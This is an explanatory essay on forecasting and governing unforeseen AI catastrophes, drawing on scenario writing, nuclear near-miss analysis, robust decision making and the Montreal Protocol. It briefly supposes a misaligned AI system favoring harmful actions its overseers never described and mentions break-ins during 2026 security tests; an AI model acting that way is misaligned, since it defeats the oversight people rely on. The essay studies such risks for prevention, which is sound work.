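*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making it a permanent job to think of new catastrophes. One group writes a detailed story of an AI disaster. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such a disaster would happen and how much damage it would do. The organizers add the result to a running estimate of the total risk, publish it, and commission the next story.

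The US Treasury already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one of its scenarios, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, and the wind carries radioactive cesium about 10 kilometers. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. The Treasury didn't ask how likely the attack was, so the exercise isn't evidence that underwriters can judge the probability of an unprecedented event.

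Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined:

total risk = observed + imagined + unimagined

Their mathematical model is a *Lévy process*, which here combines a steady trend, small random changes and sudden large losses, but the analysis concerns only the sudden losses. If a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and causes an average loss of ξ, its expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. Each new story moves one type of catastrophe from the unimagined group to the imagined group, where underwriters can estimate λ and ξ.

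Carpenter and colleagues then consider analysts who don't write scenarios but notice each imagined risk anyway with probability π. On average, their estimate falls short by:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

for each type of catastrophe. Suppose an imagined attack has a 1% yearly chance and would cost $50 billion, so its expected cost is $500 million a year. If these analysts had a 30% chance of thinking of it, their estimate would be too low by $350 million on average. They would also underestimate how much losses could vary. The advantage of writing scenarios is greatest at the start and shrinks if other analysts improve. The organizers should continue until another round costs more than it is worth, counting both the better estimate and any precautions the story suggests.

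These results follow almost directly from the assumptions. The shortfall is measured against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk, and the model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If they gave the attack a 3% chance each year when the true chance was 1%, their estimate would be $1 billion too high, a larger error than leaving the attack out. The experiments on heart attack patients and car failures suggest that describing a possibility separately tends to inflate its probability. Keeping the underwriters independent of the writers should help, because independent underwriters have no stake in the story and can assign it a probability near zero.

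A story can also be too specific. The chance of a bomb at one street corner at 11 a.m. on one date is practically zero, so the underwriters have to estimate the chance of a wider class of events, such as radioactive bombs in American cities. If two stories belong to overlapping classes, the running total includes some disasters twice.

The process would probably work well for known omissions. Johnston and colleagues described the surface reactions but didn't estimate their effect, and these rules would have required somebody to do so. The process might also uncover a mechanism nobody had thought of, which averaging can't do. But writers tend to imagine disasters like those they already know. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note that 12 of 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency were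 about terrorism. To counter this tendency, they choose three yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether the harm is intended, and find a scenario for each of the eight combinations. This makes the scenarios more varied, but only in the chosen features.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate never includes risks nobody has imagined, and that a long list of scenarios could make analysts overconfident about what remains. The method also excludes slow changes by design, so it is poorly suited to studying gradual disempowerment. Published scenarios might teach criminals new methods, and a misaligned AI system might favor harmful actions its overseers hadn't described. Some scenarios may therefore have to stay private, which makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. The process is still a proposal, since Carpenter and colleagues didn't test it on AI risk.

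### Anomalies and near misses

A measurement can reveal a missing mechanism before anyone understands it. The scientists at Halley could see that October ozone had fallen by more than a third without knowing about chemistry on polar clouds. But they needed money, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, recalls that the British government stopped funding its ozone scientists in Antarctica in 1985, when it still opposed strong controls on CFCs. The American chemical industry's trade association paid for the work instead. It didn't want controls either, but it wanted the question settled so that companies could plan.

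People may not act on a correct measurement if it contradicts their models. Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that during the treaty negotiations, most scientists considered the ozone hole an anomaly because it didn't fit the models and might have had a natural cause. This caution had some merit. The record heat of 2023 also looked like possible evidence of a missing mechanism, but natural variation now seems to explain most of it.

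Monitoring for surprises means trading false alarms against delay. Suppose a quantity normally varies by 5% from year to year (one standard deviation), and an unknown process starts to reduce it by 1% a year. An alarm set at two standard deviations would typically go off after about ten years, and one set at three after about 15. But with 50 such indicators and nothing wrong, the two-deviation setting would give about one false alarm a year, and the three-deviation setting about one every 15 years. Somebody has to investigate each alarm, and people who have seen many false ones may stop taking them seriously.

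Near misses can provide warnings sooner than disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analyzed them since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. Analysts take what went wrong at a plant as given, then use a risk model to calculate the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. Suppose an event disables one safety system, and the remaining two would fail independently, with probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. The conditional probability of core damage is then 1 in 5,000. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000, so this event would be a precursor but not a significant one.

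A 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows why this is useful. A relief valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, partly because the reactor was running at low power. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there hadn't received an effective warning about the Davis-Besse incident.

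The calculation depends on the risk model, so it can misjudge an event caused by a process the model lacks. The investigation avoids this problem because it starts from what happened. If people report a near miss and investigate it properly, they can discover an unknown mechanism behind it before that mechanism causes a disaster.

Near misses are hard to analyze for AI because, according to Jackson and colleagues, they are poorly documented. Public databases often record that an incident occurred without saying which AI capabilities were involved, and trackers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. Companies also have reasons to publicize successes more than failures. To analyze the break-ins during Anthropic's 2026 security tests the way nuclear near misses are analyzed, we would have to estimate the chance that each remaining safeguard would also have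 failed, and there is little data for that.

Reporting is becoming less voluntary. New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53 requires them to assess catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A rule based only on actual deaths or damage would exclude near misses, which may cause no harm. Jackson and colleagues recommend protecting people who report in good faith, and point to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a neutral channel created because companies were reluctant to give data directly to regulators. Reports should include a free-text description of what happened, so that nobody has to fit an unfamiliar cause into a standard list.

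Workshop participants also proposed recording every assumption in a risk model and the evidence for it, and reviewing the model whenever an assumption looks doubtful rather than only on a fixed date. This would help with mechanisms that modelers left out knowingly. If the ozone modelers had recorded the assumption "surface reactions too slow to matter", they would have had an obvious one to check first when the Halley measurements arrived.

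### Precautions that work in many futures

Some precautions help even if nobody foresees what will go wrong. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly, because nobody can foresee all the combinations of failures. Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research, lists Perrow's remedies, which include simplifying the system and adding buffers and delays so that people have time to respond. But every added safety feature also complicates the system, can create new ways to fail, and may encourage managers to take more risks.

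*Robust decision making* is a method for choosing such precautions. Planners compare options across many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them, instead of the one that does best in the future they think most likely. Suppose a government can afford only one of two precautions against an AI disaster, and expects these losses:

| Precaution | Loss if the disaster follows the expected pathway | Loss if it follows any other pathway |
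|---|---|---|
| A defense designed for the expected pathway | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| General ability to respond and recover | $6 billion | $8 billion |

If the expected pathway has an 80% chance, the specialized defense is slightly better, with an average loss of $5.6 billion compared with $6.4 billion for the general ability. Below 75%, the general ability is better. The government therefore needs to judge only whether its forecasters are right about the pathway at least 75% of the time, which doesn't require a precise probability. Choosing the general ability when the specialized defense would have been better costs $4 billion, while the opposite mistake costs $12 billion. Someone still has to estimate the $8 billion, and an unconceived mechanism could defeat the general precaution too.

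The British government's pandemic plans resembled the specialized defense. Influenza was at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues say that the preparations failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid. They recommend that governments prepare for AI crises by asking which abilities would be useful in many scenarios, such as being able to shut down a deployed system or coordinate with other countries.

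In their pilot, mobilizing institutions and working with other countries ranked highest under most of the decision rules they tried. The order changed under a stricter rule that counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright, with containing deployed AI systems helping in 32% of scenarios and mobilizing institutions in only 4%. The team rated just 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, so the rankings are weak evidence. The scenarios also all came from four familiar classes of threat. The method can favor precautions that are likely to work against a mechanism nobody has thought of, but it can't test them against one.

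### How the Montreal Protocol allowed for new science

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required countries to hold their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Developing countries with low consumption could wait ten more years.

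The cause of the ozone hole was still unsettled. Benedick writes that the science remained speculative and that no ozone loss had been measured at middle latitudes. According to NJIT's timeline of the episode, *Additional Dates of Interest*, the Antarctic expedition found in October 1987 that chlorine chemicals were mainly responsible. Benedick dates the proof to March 1988, when an expert panel also reported losses over the Northern Hemisphere.

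The Montreal Protocol was based on a well-founded forecast that CFCs would eventually destroy ozone high in the stratosphere. It limited the chemicals themselves, so it also reduced the chlorine available for reactions on polar clouds, a mechanism missing from the forecast. A treaty that tried to protect only the air at 40 kilometers would have done nothing for Antarctica. Similarly, withdrawing a dangerous AI system blocks every pathway to harm that depends on it, while a filter for questions about biological weapons blocks only one.

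The 1987 cuts were much too small to prevent the ozone hole, which had already begun to form at far lower CFC levels than the cuts would have allowed. The 1985 assessment implies that if companies released CFCs at about 80% of the 1985 rate, the two main CFCs would eventually reach about 0.8 and 2.2 parts per billion, compared with 0.17 and 0.285 in 1980. At half the 1985 rate, they would reach roughly 0.5 and 1.4, or about three and five times their 1980 levels.

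The treaty therefore depended on its provisions for revision. Article 6 required the member countries to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels. If they couldn't agree unanimously, they could tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, as long as the countries in favor accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. The decision bound every member, normally within about six months of official notice. Canceling the 50% cut required two-thirds of the votes, from countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of consumption. Members could also add chemicals to the list.

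The members used these provisions almost immediately. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that they adopted further cuts in London in June 1990, based on the Article 6 reviews. They agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 moved the date to 1996. The number of controlled chemicals eventually rose from 8 to more than 90.

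This is the best example here of a rule that worked despite a missing mechanism, but the circumstances were favorable. Scientists identified the mechanism within months of the signing, and companies found substitutes for CFCs. A similar review cycle would be far too slow for AI. If the length of the software tasks that AI can do keeps doubling every 135 days, as it did in 2025, it will grow about 1,800-fold in four years. Withdrawing a system may also be impossible once its developer has released it for anyone to download. CFCs also stay in the air for decades, but their harm built up slowly enough that a late correction still prevented most of it.

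### Thresholds for dangers that someone has named

In an *if-then commitment*, an AI company promises to take extra precautions once a system reaches a dangerous capability. For example, a company might promise stronger security if a system can give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. One advantage, Mengesha and colleagues point out, is that nobody has to predict when a system will reach the threshold. Preparing the response in advance also saves time.

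But companies can set thresholds only for dangers that somebody has already named. If a system causes harm through an ability that isn't on the list, the commitment doesn't apply. Even for listed dangers, the thresholds differ among companies, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a system has crossed one. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are open to interpretation, and a company under pressure from competitors has a reason to interpret them in its own favor.

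The Montreal Protocol also began with a list, but it set a schedule for reviewing the list and allowed a vote to bind reluctant members. Companies can strengthen or weaken their own commitments whenever they like. As one improvement, a developer could promise to pause the relevant use of a system after any serious incident whose cause isn't in its risk model. This would cover some mechanisms that no one had thought of, though only those that produce a visible incident before they cause a catastrophe.

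Such a rule would sometimes stop harmless systems. Suppose each pause costs $100 million and 20 of every 21 are unnecessary. The 21 pauses together cost $2.1 billion, so they are worthwhile if the one justified pause prevents more than $2.1 billion in harm. A company bears most of the cost of a pause but may bear little of the harm the pause prevents, which is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company.

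Deciding when a precaution should end is also hard. No evidence can rule out a mechanism that nobody has thought of, so the possibility of one could justify delaying any technology forever. Carpenter and colleagues warn against adopting the most restrictive rules just because someone has written a story in which the world ends. A pause could expire after a fixed period unless investigators find a specific reason to extend it. This would limit the delay caused by a false alarm, but a short deadline could end a justified pause too early. Scientists needed more than two years and two Antarctic expeditions, for example, to establish what was causing the ozone hole.
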